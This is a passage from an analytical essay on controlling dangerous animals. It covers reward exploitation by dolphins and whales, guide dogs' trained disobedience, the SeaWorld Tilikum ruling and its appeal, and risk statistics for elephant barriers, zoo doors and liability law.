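The experiment can't show how this happened, because the observers recorded the alerts that handlers called. A handler might have cued the dog by slowing down or staring at the paper, or might have mistaken ordinary sniffing for an alert. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* explains that recognising and calling a change in the dog's behaviour is part of the handler's job. The study also had no rooms with real drugs or explosives, so it doesn't show how often the same teams would have found them.

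One remedy is to test dogs with handlers who don't know where the scent is, or whether there is any. Swapping handlers is less useful, because it also changes how the dog works. *You Are Not My Handler!* (Jamieson, Baxter and Murray, 2018) found that nine dogs were more accurate and less distracted with a familiar handler.

### Rewards earned without the purpose

Kelly, a dolphin at a marine institute in Mississippi, is a popular example of an animal exploiting a reward. The best source seems to be a newspaper article, de Rohan's *Why dolphins are deep thinkers* (The Guardian, 2003). To keep the pools clean, the trainers gave the dolphins a fish for each piece of litter they handed over. Kelly hid paper under a rock at the bottom of her pool. When a trainer passed, she tore off a piece, exchanged it for a fish, and went back for another piece.

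She later caught a gull that had flown into the pool and got many fish for it. After that she saved a fish from her meals, hid it under the rock, and used it as bait for more gulls when no trainers were around.

A newspaper anecdote can't establish how Kelly learned any of this. Wet paper tears easily, so she may have torn a sheet by accident and repeated what earned her a fish. Saving a fish to catch a gull is harder to explain that way, because she had to give up food now to get more later. Either way, she followed the trainers' rule but defeated its purpose. If she tears a sheet into ten pieces, she earns ten fish instead of one, and the litter stays in the pool longer.

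If the trainers had instead given the dolphins a fish each evening that the pool was clean, a dolphin wouldn't have known which of its actions had earned the fish, because the state of the pool depends on everything that happened that day. Trainers therefore tend to reward something immediate and easy to observe, which may differ from what they want.

The cases of the Navy's whales are less famous but better documented, because their trainers reported them. The trainers rewarded Ahab when the grabber arms came off on the target, but he sometimes approached at the wrong angle and banged the arms until they broke or shook loose. During gate training, Morgan was meant to swim through the gate to return to a buzzer on the other side of a short fence, but he swam around the fence's open end. The trainers noticed both problems because they could see the whale or the broken arms. Ahab would have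 been harder to correct if his method hadn't damaged the equipment.

The U.S. Navy avoids some of this risk by giving its animals tasks that people can check. According to its *FAQ*, dolphins mark every mine or swimmer in an area, and people decide which swimmers are enemies. A dolphin can't tell enemy swimmers from others, so trying to reward it for finding enemies would reward some other behavior.

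### When the reward loses its value

Food stops working as a reward once the animal has had enough (satiation). Ishmael ate about 100 pounds of fish a day, and a routine reward was about one pound, so his trainers could give him roughly 100 rewards a day. At one every 30 seconds, as in early boat training, they would have run out in about 50 minutes. Trips to sea could last several hours, so they had to reward him less often. A falcon that has caught and eaten its own prey poses the same problem, since the falconer has no reward left to offer it that day.

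Keepers can make an animal want food again by withholding it. When a whale's motivation was very low, Bowers and Henderson's team occasionally cut its diet or gave it nothing for 24 hours, and the whale usually worked better the next day. But this only helps if the whale is unmotivated because it has had enough to eat. In February 1971 Ahab stopped eating, and his interest in food stayed low for about three weeks. Morgan sometimes refused food for a day or two in the mating season, and the trainers kept him in on several occasions because they feared losing control of him.

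An animal can also want the reward and still refuse. Ishmael showed no loss of appetite before he disappeared. Morgan learned within a day to swim in and out of a floating pen, but after the staff shut him in and towed the pen to another site, he wouldn't enter it again unless they tricked him. They gave up after several weeks. The fish were as good as before, but he had learned that he might be shut in and moved.

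### Guide dogs that refuse commands

Most of these failures involve an animal not doing what its trainer wanted. But guide dog schools teach dogs to disobey in some situations, because a blind person may tell a dog to walk into danger. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience.

A guide dog first learns to obey "forward", to stop at kerbs, and to steer around obstacles with enough room for a person beside it. A sighted instructor then gives it a command that is unsafe to obey, saying "forward" as a colleague drives a car across their path. If the dog steps out, the instructor stops it and they try again. If it stands still or backs away, it gets praise or food. The instructor repeats this with different cars, streets and hazards, such as the edge of a railway platform, so that the dog learns to respond to the danger and not to one particular car. The dog also has to keep obeying when the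 way is clear.

The dog's judgement is limited to this kind of refusal. Its owner chooses the route, listens to the traffic and decides when to cross. The owner also learns very little from a refusal, since the dog may have stopped for a car, a puddle or an interesting smell. Suppose an owner says "forward" 20 times a day and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A dog that refuses every dangerous command and 1% of the safe ones would refuse about 80 times a year, and only about seven of those commands would be dangerous. The owner has to respect all 80 refusals, or at least check each time, to benefit from the seven.

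Many dogs never reach this standard, even though schools breed them for the work and prepare them from puppyhood. Schools commonly report that about 50% to 70% of their dogs qualify. The rest usually fail because of their health or their behaviour, such as being fearful or easily distracted.

Training with rewards generally depends on the keeper controlling the animal's food and on the trainer planning what to reward. The keeper has less control once a whale or falcon can catch its own food. For a guide dog's owner, planning by the dog's instructors matters most. The owner can't see an approaching car and may be unable to tell whether the dog is right to refuse to cross, so the owner's safety depends on instructors who could see the danger and rewarded the dog for responding correctly.

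## Warning signs and recall signals in the SeaWorld record

On 24 February 2010 a killer whale called Tilikum killed Dawn Brancheau, an experienced trainer at SeaWorld's marine park in Orlando, Florida. SeaWorld trained its whales with rewards. As further safeguards, it taught trainers to recognise the signs of an attack and taught whales to leave a person when they heard a signal. After Brancheau's death the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, cited SeaWorld for exposing trainers to a known danger, and the company contested the citation. The fullest account of the case is *Secretary of Labor v. SeaWorld of Florida, LLC*, the 2012 decision by Ken Welsch, a judge at the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), who heard nine days of evidence.

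### SeaWorld's safeguards

An average adult killer whale at SeaWorld weighed about 6,000 pounds (2.7 tonnes), and Tilikum weighed twice that. Trainers used "waterwork" to mean being with a whale in water above their knees. They called everything else "drywork", including lying on a ledge just below the surface.

Before anyone swam with a whale, trainers taught it to ignore people in the water unless one of them gave it a signal. At first the whale swam laps while the trainers stood on dry ground and rewarded it for swimming past them. Then they waded in, and eventually they swam in the middle of the pool and tried to distract it. If a whale did something unwanted, they tried not to react, in case reacting rewarded the behavior.

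New trainers waited 18 months to two years before coming within five feet of a killer whale, and more than three years before deciding for themselves how to handle one. They learned to look for precursors, behaviours that warn of aggression. SeaWorld's long list of these included avoiding eye contact, opening the eyes wider, vocalising, turning sideways, pulling away from the trainer, slapping the tail and changing the pace of an approach. Kelly Flaherty Clark, who ran animal training in Orlando, testified that she expected her trainers to recognise "any kind of precursor to an unwanted killer whale behavior".

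If an interaction went wrong anyway, a colleague watching could call the whale away by slapping the water or playing an underwater tone. Trainers rehearsed this recall constantly, even during shows, and Flaherty Clark thought they had probably rewarded the whales for responding to it more than for anything else.

SeaWorld's parks also began sharing written incident reports in 1988, the year after a whale landed on a trainer who was riding another whale in a show. Each report described the whale's behaviour beforehand, the trainer's history with it, and every signal and reward. Managers at the other parks then added comments.

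SeaWorld had nine pages of rules specifically for Tilikum. In 1991 a trainer at a park in British Columbia slipped into a pool with him and two other whales. The whales kept her from getting out, and she died. In 1999 a man who had apparently hidden in the Orlando park overnight died in Tilikum's pool, though nobody established what part the whale played. SeaWorld never allowed waterwork with Tilikum and warned new staff that they might not survive if they fell in with him. Trainers did try to teach him to move away from a person in the water, using a pool whose floor they could raise until he could not swim. They never considered him safe with swimmers, but a few of the most experienced trainers could still do drywork within his reach.

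### When the signals failed

Brancheau died during drywork in front of restaurant guests. She lay on her back on a ledge in ankle-deep water, and Tilikum was supposed to copy her by rolling over. Instead he pulled her into the pool. A colleague sounded the alarm and played the recall tone, and trainers slapped the water. Tilikum did not respond to the tone or the slaps, and it took staff about 45 minutes to get him into a smaller pool and reach her. SeaWorld's employees testified that he had shown no warning signs and that Brancheau had followed the rules.

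Two months earlier, a whale called Keto had killed a trainer at Loro Parque, a park in Tenerife. SeaWorld owned Keto and had helped the park set up its training programme. The incident report describes a recall that worked and one that failed in the same session. Keto had been making mistakes, so the trainer waited until the whale seemed calm and then asked for the tone that called him to the stage. Keto came, but when the trainer began to swim away, the whale left the stage and pushed him to the bottom. Keto ignored a slap on the water meant to recall him. After a second slap he surfaced, apparently in response, but he took a breath and went back to the trainer.

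Rehearsals couldn't reveal this weakness in the recall signal, because trainers can't safely practise calling a whale away from an attack, only from something it is willing to leave. Even many successful rehearsals therefore give trainers very little evidence of what a whale will do when it wants to stay.

Recall signals had failed before. During a 2004 show in Texas, the whale Kyuquot repeatedly jumped on a trainer and ignored the signals. In San Diego in 2006, the whale Kasatka held a trainer by the foot for several minutes, much of it underwater, and didn't respond to stage calls or emergency tones. After the Texas incident, a manager wrote that he couldn't recall any whale responding to a slap, a food bucket or any other distraction "in these types of incidents". Voice of the Orcas (2013), a blog critical of SeaWorld, carries what appears to be the government's legal brief, which counts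 at least seventeen cases since 1989.

These cases probably exaggerate how often recall fails, since an attack that a signal stopped in its first second might never have become an incident. But SeaWorld's staff didn't claim many such successes. Brian Rokeach, a supervisor who was on the stage at Loro Parque when Keto attacked, testified that there "hasn't been a lot of success in that specific scenario".

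### A hundred incident reports

SeaWorld produced 100 incident reports between 1988 and 2009, twelve of which recorded a trainer's injury or death. The true number of incidents was higher. Chuck Tompkins, who oversaw the animals at all the parks, admitted that "we missed a few". SeaWorld wrote no report on the 1999 death, because nobody had seen it, and none on Brancheau's. Its manuals didn't say when a trainer had to file a report.

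The count of twelve injuries is uncertain. The main text of the OSHRC decision includes the death at Loro Parque in the twelve, but a footnote says Tompkins's count excluded that death, Brancheau's death, and serious injuries to another Loro Parque trainer in 2007.

Managers often commented frankly on the reports. In 2002, one manager wrote that the whales "should never be viewed as routine, nor predictable". But the company usually explained an incident by saying that a trainer had missed something. The standard form included a question about whether the employee had contributed to the accident, and in 1998 one commenter wanted to drop it because the answer was always yes. The commenter reasoned that SeaWorld had conditioned every part of the whale's behaviour, so any breakdown had to come from the people who did the conditioning.

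Welsch called this a "closed system". The list had so many precursors that a reviewer who already knew an attack had followed could usually find one, so no incident could count against the theory that whales give warning. Brancheau's death should have been an exception, since SeaWorld insisted there had been no precursor and no error. Yet its expert witness, the former SeaWorld trainer Jeffrey Andrews, blamed her. He wrote that Tilikum had seized her floating hair out of curiosity because the sensation was unfamiliar. Andrews hadn't spoken to the eyewitnesses, who disagreed about whether the whale had taken her by the hair or the arm. Flaherty Clark testified that trainers had worked beside Tilikum with loose ponytails since he arrived in 1992, and that he had never reacted to one.

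Precursors are much less useful for predicting an attack than for explaining one afterward. Tompkins estimated that SeaWorld's trainers had held about 1.6 million sessions with killer whales over 22 years. If one session in 100 included a precursor on the list, that would be 16,000 sessions, or 160 for every incident report, and a trainer who stopped each time would nearly always have stopped unnecessarily.

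Managers also sometimes criticized the decision to stop a show. In 1999, seven years before Kasatka dragged one of her trainers underwater, she ignored the same trainer's signals during a show in San Diego, circled the pool quickly and tried to grab his hands and feet. He got out, and his colleague ended the show. Michael Scarpuzzi, a senior manager, responded with two pages of criticism. He wrote that there had been no need to cut the show short and that doing so had given the whale control of it. He had a point about training, because a whale that wants a session to end may learn that aggression ends it, but trainers who expect a reprimand for stopping will stop less often.

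### What a low rate of attacks can show

Tompkins argued that SeaWorld could predict its whales' behaviour with more than 98% accuracy. He calculated the number of sessions by multiplying an average of 20 whales by ten sessions a day, 365 days a year, for 22 years, then compared the total with the twelve injuries.

These figures don't produce 98%. Twelve injuries in 1.6 million sessions is one in about 134,000, so 99.999% of sessions would have passed without an injury. If whales had behaved unpredictably in 2% of sessions, that would have been 32,000 sessions. Welsch gave the estimate no weight, but for other reasons. It rested on guesses, depended on trainers reporting their own incidents, and left out close calls. It also counted moving a whale to another pool and a 20-minute show as one session each, whether or not anyone was within the whale's reach. If people were within reach in only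 a tenth of the sessions, and all the injuries happened in those, the risk in each of them would be ten times as high.

Even if one in 134,000 were right, it would not make injuries rare for the company. If each contact carries an independent risk *p* of an attack, the chance of at least one attack in *n* contacts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

SeaWorld's 20 whales had 73,000 sessions a year by Tompkins's count. If *p*, the chance of an injury in a single session, is 1/134,000, the chance of at least one injury across all sessions is 42% in any one year and 93% over five years. A trainer who did five sessions a day, 220 days a year, would have about an 8% chance of an injury in ten years.

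A keeper usually has to work in the other direction, estimating *p* from a safe record. As in the earlier enclosure example, *n* safe contacts leave a 95% upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*. After 10,000 safe contacts, the risk per contact could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, there would be a 95% chance of at least one attack in the next 10,000 contacts. A safe record therefore can't rule out an attack over the same number of future contacts.

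Tilikum, for example, had about 18 years of daily exposure to ponytails without reacting, or roughly 6,500 days, if Flaherty Clark was right. At 95% confidence, that rules out only a rate above one reaction every six years. His record was therefore consistent with his having seized Brancheau's hair, even though he had never reached for anyone's before.

It would take 300,000 safe contacts, or 82 years at ten a day, to show that a whale attacks less than once in 100,000 contacts. Nobody can do this for a single whale, so the only way to get enough contacts is to pool the records of many whales, as Tompkins did. This assumes that all the whales are equally dangerous. SeaWorld plainly didn't believe that, since it wrote separate rules for Tilikum. If one whale in 20 were responsible for all the attacks, its risk would be 20 times the average.

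The bound also fails if the whale changes, for example as it grows up. In a comment dated the day of the Loro Parque death, a SeaWorld manager wrote that male whales seemed to become less consistent as they approached adolescence, and asked whether the company should limit waterwork with them. Contacts from before such a change are weak evidence about the risk after it, so the keeper has to restart the count, but often doesn't know that anything has changed.

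The risk can also vary from hour to hour. Suppose a whale attacks only when it is agitated, and it is agitated in 1% of contacts. Then only 100 of 10,000 safe contacts were with an agitated whale, so the upper bound on the risk from an agitated whale is 3 in 100, not 3 in 10,000. Careful trainers will have even less evidence, because they end sessions when a whale seems agitated.

### The ruling and the dissent

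US law requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious harm, if those hazards can feasibly be removed or materially reduced. ISHN's *SeaWorld questions ethics of OSHA investigator* quotes a statement in which SeaWorld called OSHA's allegations "unsupported by any evidence or precedent". At the hearing, SeaWorld argued that its training already controlled the risk, so no recognised hazard remained. It also compared its whales to violent tenants, whose crimes a landlord can't be expected to foresee. Welsch pointed out that this comparison contradicted the claim that the whales were predictable. He added that SeaWorld, unlike a landlord, decided when its employees met the whales.

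OSHA's expert, the biologist David Duffus, had spent his career studying wild killer whales. He testified that SeaWorld's training "does work" but "does not work all the time". He also thought Tilikum had acted much like a wild killer whale hunting seals. That comparison is less convincing, because Duffus had no experience training whales and no wild killer whale is known to have killed a person. Andrews thought Tilikum had been playing. The motive mattered little to Welsch's decision, since a person held underwater is in the same danger either way.

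Welsch found that SeaWorld had broken the law. Two whales trained by its methods had killed two trainers within two months, so in his view the training hadn't reduced the hazard enough. He also held that an employer can't shift its duty to employees by relying on them to spot precursors and react in a split second. He rejected OSHA's charge that the violation was wilful, because SeaWorld took safety seriously. He cut the proposed $70,000 penalty to $7,000.

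SeaWorld appealed and lost by two votes to one in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014), with Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissenting. Judge Judith Rogers, writing for the majority, treated SeaWorld's precautions as evidence that it knew about the danger. She also cited California inspectors who had investigated the 2006 attack. They issued no citation but warned in 2007 that only ending all work in the water could guarantee trainers' safety. SeaWorld argued that its trainers had knowingly accepted the risk. Rogers replied that Congress had placed the duty to keep workers safe on employers, whatever risks the workers accept.

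In his dissent, Brett Kavanaugh argued that Congress, the states and the courts that hear injury claims could decide when a risk is too high for willing participants, but that the Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, could not. He relied mainly on a 1986 case about a chemical manufacturer, which held that the normal activities of a dangerous industry can't themselves count as a recognised hazard. He argued that close contact with whales was as much a part of SeaWorld's show as tackling is of American football, and the department accepted that it couldn't ban tackling. The majority answered that SeaWorld hadn't raised the football comparison before the commission, that its shows had gone on without close contact, and that it had never claimed to have lost money as a result.

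Kavanaugh called the whale show "somewhat dangerous" and took no position on whether it was too dangerous, so his dissent does not support the claim that training had made the whales safe. The trainers' consent is also hard to rely on. They knew the work was dangerous, but the company's estimate of the danger was badly flawed, and its usual account of past incidents implied that a good enough trainer could avoid them.

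SeaWorld decided in August 2014 not to appeal further, according to Law360's *Sea World of Florida, LLC v. Thomas Perez*. The government has since moved towards Kavanaugh's view. OSHA proposed in *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025) to stop applying the general duty to inherently risky work where removing the hazard would fundamentally alter the activity and the employer has made reasonable efforts to control it. The proposal lists "animal handling and performance" among the fields it may cover. A critic in The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* fears that other industries will ask for the same exemption. Haynes Boone's *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (2026) still describes the rule as a proposal.

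### Keeping trainers out of reach

Welsch approved a remedy that kept trainers behind a barrier or at a minimum distance during shows. SeaWorld had already stopped waterwork in its shows after Brancheau's death, and its trainers now stayed ten feet from Tilikum. Duffus testified that five to eight feet of dry land would be enough to stop Tilikum from seizing anyone.

Training and watching for precursors are meant to lower *p*, the risk in each contact, but a keeper can't easily tell whether they have. Distance lowers *n*, the number of contacts in which an attack is possible. Anyone can measure it, and it still protects the keeper if the whale gives no warning or ignores the recall.

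The ruling applied only to performances, because Welsch accepted that caring for the whales required some contact. SeaWorld's head of veterinary services testified that staff could do many procedures from behind a low wall, or in a medical pool with a floor that lifts to restrict the whale's movement. Some danger remained, and in September 2024 a killer whale injured a trainer in Orlando during a training exercise. The US Department of Labor proposed fining SeaWorld $16,550 for allowing close contact. The Animal Welfare Institute's *Another OSHA Fine Spotlights SeaWorld Safety Issues* reports that the injury happened in the medical pool and that SeaWorld contested the citation.

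SeaWorld's original system relied mainly on the keeper's advantage in planning. Its staff decided what to reward and expected to foresee an attack in time to avoid it. Once a whale had hold of someone, planning was of little use, and staff had only limited control of the whale's space, through nets, gates and movable floors. These were slow and partly depended on the whale's cooperation. When staff at Loro Parque tried to shut Keto in another pool to reach the trainer, Keto played with the closing gate and kept it open until they put a net in the water.

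## Barriers, distance and bans on keeping

After Dawn Brancheau's death, SeaWorld kept its trainers out of the whales' reach during shows. Elephant keepers had been trying something similar since 1989, but their problem was harder because they have to touch their animals. Captive elephants walk less than wild ones, so keepers must regularly clean and trim their feet.

### Working through a barrier

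In free contact, the keeper goes into the elephant's space and relies on it to obey. In protected contact, the keeper stays outside and the elephant comes to the barrier, where it puts a foot or an ear through an opening in exchange for food. The keeper uses no physical punishment. The elephant can walk away whenever it likes, and if it does the wrong thing, it gets another try.

In free contact, an elephant that ignores an order to step back may be about to crush the keeper against a wall, which is why free-contact training, according to the AVMA, aims for 100% compliance. With a barrier between them, the same refusal only delays the keeper by a few minutes. The keeper's safety then depends on the strength of the barrier and on staying out of reach of the trunk, rather than on the elephant's obedience.

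SeaWorld needed rewards both to make its orcas perform and to keep their trainers alive. In protected contact, a barrier protects the keeper, so rewards only have to get the elephant to cooperate.

### The San Diego trials

Priest, who worked for the Zoological Society of San Diego, describes how its Wild Animal Park tested the method. A 45-day pilot in 1989 involved one African and one Asian bull, and both responded well. In April 1991, three months after an elephant killed the keeper Pam Orsi, the park began a six-month trial with the same two bulls and a cow of each species. The elephant manager and supervisor considered these animals "worst cases" because of their temperament or aggression. Success with difficult animals is better evidence that the method works than success with the gentlest ones.

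In 1992 the society spent nearly $500,000 on new facilities, sent all its elephant keepers to classes in behaviour theory and made them pass written exams. That October the park moved its Asian herd to protected contact. The keepers relied only on the elephants' liking for apples, carrots and other treats, not on hunger as falconers do, since the elephants still got their normal hay.

The African bull elephant, Chico, learned to stand beside the barrier with his ear through a port while a keeper drew blood, and to hold up a foot for as long as ten minutes. Priest puts the keepers' access to him at nearly 100%, with a slight dip during musth. The barrier let keepers do more with bulls that were too dangerous to handle in free contact.

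The trials tested whether elephants would cooperate, and they did, but the trials couldn't show that protected contact prevents deaths. The society had 15 elephants. At the earlier estimate of one death a year for every 300 American zoo elephants, it could expect one death every 20 years under the old system, so a year or two without a death was very little evidence that the new system was safer.

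Wilson, Perdue and colleagues (2015), in *Rates of reinforcement and measures of compliance in free and protected contact*, recorded elephants' baths in free and protected contact. Keepers gave food nearly eight times as often in protected contact, but the elephants still refused more often. In free contact, keepers used the ankus about as often as they gave food. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the extra refusals may be good for the elephants because they reflect a degree of choice. Keepers can allow these refusals more safely from behind a barrier.

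### The American rule on shared space

The Association of Zoos and Aquariums (AZA), which accredits zoos in the United States, endorsed protected contact in principle in 1993 but didn't adopt a binding policy until 2011. AZA's *Accreditation Standards & Related Policies* (2019) lists September 2014 as the deadline for zoos to stop letting staff share unrestricted space with elephants, with extensions until June 2017 for zoos that needed time to rebuild. A keeper's head or torso may not cross the line of the barrier unless the elephant is tethered by at least one front and one back leg, and staff must attach the tethers from outside.

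The policy makes exceptions for crises, medical emergencies and births. Staff may go in with an elephant that is critically ill or has fallen and can't get up, with a calf up to 24 months old that they are hand-rearing, and in rare cases with an old cow that needs special care. The policy also lists activities that don't qualify, including baths, foot care, blood tests, transport and encounters with donors or guests. Without this list, a zoo could call almost any routine task an exception.

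AZA's *2023 Accreditation Standards & Related Policies* kept the rule on shared space and banned the ankus (bullhook). AZA (2025) then proposed cutting its elephant standards from 72 to 36, but didn't highlight any change to that rule. The rule binds only AZA's members, which held about half of North America's elephants in 2008.

AZA adopted the rule three years before an elephant caretaker died in Maine in 2014, although International Business Times linked the rule to that death. An AZA spokesman explained that "there were simply too many accidents".

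### Deaths since the change

The Association of Zoos and Aquariums' policy cites only "preliminary information" that time in shared space with elephants increases the risk to keepers. In 2008 the American Veterinary Medical Association found no good data comparing the safety of handlers who share space with elephants and those who work from behind a barrier. *A review of injuries caused by elephants in captivity* (Gore, Hutchins and Ray, 2006) collected cases from newspapers, zoo staff and a European elephant group, and found that the three sources differed in quality and detail.

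The strongest claim for protected contact came from the animal rights group PETA, which counted 15 people killed by captive elephants in the United States over 20 years, none of them in zoos that used the method, according to Safety+Health's *Group urges OSHA to prohibit direct worker contact with elephants*. How much this shows depends on how common protected contact was. If it had made up a quarter of all contact with elephants and had been just as dangerous as free contact, the chance of all 15 deaths happening outside it would have been about 1%. If it had made up a tenth, the chance would have been 21%. Protected contact was almost unknown at the start of those 20 years, and in 2008 about half of zoos and every circus still used free contact.

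PETA's record of no deaths ended in October 2013, when an elephant at the Dickerson Park Zoo in Missouri killed John Bradford, who had managed the zoo's elephants for 25 years. NBC News' *Elephant kills Missouri zookeeper, won't be euthanized* reports that the zoo had a protected-contact policy for the elephant, a 41-year-old female named Patience. AP's *Zookeeper in Missouri killed by elephant* (2013) adds that several employees were present because she had a history of aggression. Bradford was moving her through a chute about four metres long when she hesitated. According to News Sniffer's *Elephant kills US zookeeper*, he reached toward her with a guide, another name for the ankus, to coax her forward. She lunged, knocked him into the chute and crushed him.

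Bradford's death is evidence more about how people use barriers than about whether barriers hold. If he had waited for Patience to move, or lured her with food from further away, she probably couldn't have reached him. But a keeper who has a schedule to meet will often be tempted to lean in when an elephant refuses to move.

*Dangerous and Endangered* (2022), by Born Free USA, which campaigns against keeping wild animals in captivity, lists 168 dangerous incidents involving elephants in North America from 1990 to 2017, including 17 that killed someone. If this total includes the eight deaths that Priest counted in the five years to 1994, about nine remain for 1995 to 2017, or 0.4 a year. This is much lower than the 1.6 a year of the early 1990s, but those years may have been unusually bad. It is also lower than the 0.7 a year in the 13 years before 1990, when Priest counted nine deaths, but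 chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in six.

The two counts also cover different areas and groups of people, and neither adjusts for the number of elephants or the hours people spent with them. Greco, Meehan and colleagues (2016) found in *Elephant Management in North American Zoos* that elephants in AZA zoos spent roughly half of the daytime in activities with staff in 2012.

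Protected contact has therefore not yet been shown to reduce deaths, though it probably does, since a barrier keeps the elephant from trampling people. Since 2013, AZA has required each zoo to report its injuries and deaths every year, along with the conditions in which they happened. Combined with data on hours of contact, these reports could show whether protected contact reduces deaths.

### Objections to protected contact

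Keepers in San Diego worried about elephants too sick to reach the barrier. The park's managers replied, according to the Los Angeles Times, that staff could lure the other elephants into the barn and then go in to the sick one. This protects the keeper from the rest of the herd but not from the sick elephant. AZA's exceptions have the same weakness, because they allow keepers to share space with an elephant mainly when it is ill, in pain or giving birth, which is when its behaviour is hardest to predict. Keepers will also have less practice at free contact when they need it, and Priest expected specialists in it to become rare.

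Elephant calves can be dangerous too. In 2012 a calf at Taronga Zoo in Sydney crushed a keeper against a fence post, and her heart stopped for five minutes. Taipei Times (2012) reports that the keeper had worked with him since his birth in 2010, so he was at most a few months over the age limit for AZA's calf exception.

Cost is another obstacle. Priest reported that the work in 1992 cost nearly $500,000, while the Los Angeles Times put the cost of the conversion at more than $1 million. If each of the 87 American zoos with elephants in 1994 had spent $500,000, the total would have been about $44 million. Priest thought zoos without the resources to keep their staff safe shouldn't have elephants.

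The San Diego elephants may have cooperated partly because free contact had already taught them to obey. Priest conceded that the cows' earlier training helped a great deal and that even the bulls had received some. He predicted that rewards alone would also work on an untrained elephant but would take longer. Later experience at the same park seems to support him. The AVMA cites a 2006 conference paper on a wild-caught herd of African elephants with no previous training as evidence that elephants can learn to give blood and have their trunks washed in protected contact without tethers.

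Protected contact has a more basic limit in Asia, where most captive elephants live (Riddle and Stremme, *Captive elephants*). A timber elephant works in a forest with a mahout on its neck, so no barrier can separate them. The AVMA considers free contact necessary for controlling an elephant outside its enclosure. Most of the mahouts surveyed in Myanmar doubted that they could tame a calf without punishment, and they would have more reason to doubt a method that forbids riding the elephant. San Diego could put its elephants behind steel barriers because it kept them for exhibition and breeding, but a logging company that did the same would have to give up the elephants' work.

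### Failures at doors

Zoos have long kept big cats behind barriers, so their accidents show what happens once a barrier is routine. Ban, Nogami and Takami (2022), in *Accidental injuries and deaths due to animals at Japanese zoos*, searched five newspaper databases for accidents from 1950 to 2022. They found 107 accidents at 54 zoos, involving 122 people:

| Outcome | People |
| --- | --- |
| Death | 25 |
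| Serious injury | 50 |
| Minor injury | 39 |
| Unknown | 8 |

Most accidents to keepers happened while they were in an enclosure with an elephant or operating the door of a big cat's enclosure, and both kinds had increased in recent years. Ban and colleagues expect elephant accidents to decrease as zoos move to protected contact, and want new safety measures to focus on the doors. Newspapers surely missed many minor injuries, and some of the increase may come from better reporting. The concentration of accidents at doors is easier to trust than the increase, because a tiger can't get through a sound wall and so most of the remaining danger is at the door.

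Fujii, Kikuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Tiger attack at a Japanese safari park*, count 11 big-cat attacks in Japan, seven of them fatal, and blame human error for the failure of safeguards. In the case they describe, a keeper opened a passage door one morning and met a tiger that should have been in its cage since the night before. In Kyoto in 2008, police suspected that a keeper had left a door between two cages unlocked, letting a tiger into the one he was cleaning (The Japan Times Weekly, *Tiger mauls zookeeper in Kyoto*, 2008). In Fukushima, a lion killed a keeper who was apparently trying to close the door between its cage and the staff passage (The Japan Times, 2023).

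Similar mistakes happen elsewhere. At the Topeka Zoo in Kansas, a keeper entered a tiger's outdoor habitat without locking the tiger indoors. Butler Eagle's *Zoo says protocols weren't followed before tiger attack* quotes a report in which the zoo said its procedures had prevented attacks for decades. In a French case recorded in ARIA, a government accident database, a keeper noticed a half-open door between a tiger's cage and the corridor. She thought she had time to close it because the tiger was eating, but a blocked lock stopped the door from shutting.

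Many of these keepers were very experienced. The man in Fukushima had worked at his park for more than 25 years. *Dutch zookeeper dies after being attacked by leopard* (Kolirin, 2026) reports that a keeper killed that October had been at her safari park for almost four decades. She was looking after two leopards indoors, according to *Zookeeper dies after she was attacked in leopard enclosure* (CBS News, 2026). Experience probably reduces mistakes, but over a long career a keeper goes through a great many doors and has a chance to make a mistake at each one.

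Suppose a tiger keeper operates doors ten times a day, 250 days a year, and leaves a door unsafe once in every 10,000 operations. The chance of at least one such mistake in a year is 22%. Over 25 years, the keeper will make about six. Most will do no harm, because the tiger is asleep or someone notices. If a second keeper checks every door and catches 99% of mistakes, the yearly chance that at least one goes uncaught falls to 0.25%. If the second keeper trusts the first and catches only 80%, that chance is about 5%.

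*Court Summary*, from New Zealand's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe New Zealand, covers a zoo curator who died after putting meat in a tiger den without closing the gates between the den and the main enclosure. She later went into the main enclosure to cut bamboo. The summary lists measures that would have helped. Two keepers should cross-check the gates, one holding the keys and the other the radio or phone, which also keeps calls from distracting the person locking up. The zoo could paint the gates' counterweights a bright colour so that anyone could see at a glance whether a gate was open. It should also fit interlocks, which prevent one gate from opening unless another is shut.

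These remedies are possible because a door's position is much easier to check than a tiger's intentions. SeaWorld's trainers had to judge whether a whale was about to attack, while a keeper at a gate only has to know whether it is closed. A working interlock removes the need for even that judgement, but hardware can fail, as the blocked lock in France shows. Some animals also learn to open latches, which is a separate problem.

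A barrier also can't protect people who choose to cross it. Most visitor accidents in the Japanese study happened when people entered the enclosures of bears and other animals, although there had been none since the 1990s. In October 2026 a tiger killed a man who had entered its enclosure at a Yorkshire wildlife park (Williams 2026, *Tiger that killed man at wildlife park will not be euthanized*).

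### Liability, licences and bans

Better doors make a kept animal less dangerous. The law can also influence whether someone keeps one in the first place, most mildly by making the keeper pay for any harm. In England and most of the United States, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable, meaning he generally has to pay even if he took every reasonable precaution.

In the 1957 English case *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus*, a small dog barked at a circus elephant called Bullu, which went after the dog and knocked over a booth with people inside. The circus was liable even though Bullu was well trained and docile. The Animals Act 1971 kept this approach. Its test is whether the species is commonly domesticated in the British Isles and whether its adults are likely to cause severe harm if unrestrained. An individual animal's good record doesn't help its keeper. This is sensible because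 a few years without incident can prove little about one animal.

Strict liability gives people a reason to keep fewer dangerous animals, since even a careful keeper has to pay if the animal hurts someone. It works less well when the keeper can't pay. Charla Nash, whom the chimpanzee Travis attacked in 2009, sued his owner for $50 million and settled with the owner's estate for about $4 million. Nobody seems to have measured how many people strict liability has discouraged from keeping dangerous animals.

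Britain's Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 requires private keepers of listed species to get a licence from their local council, which adds a check before anyone gets hurt. A vet inspects the premises, and the council must be satisfied that the applicant is suitable and the accommodation secure. The owner must also have liability insurance, which partly solves the problem of keepers who can't pay damages. Zoos and circuses are exempt, so the Act doesn't cover most professional keepers.

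Evidence about the Act's effect is poor. A 2001 study for the government found that many owners had ignored it. The number of licences is therefore a bad measure of how many dangerous animals people keep, since a fall could mean fewer animals or more owners keeping them without a licence. Some owners reportedly released big cats when the Act came in, which was still legal then.

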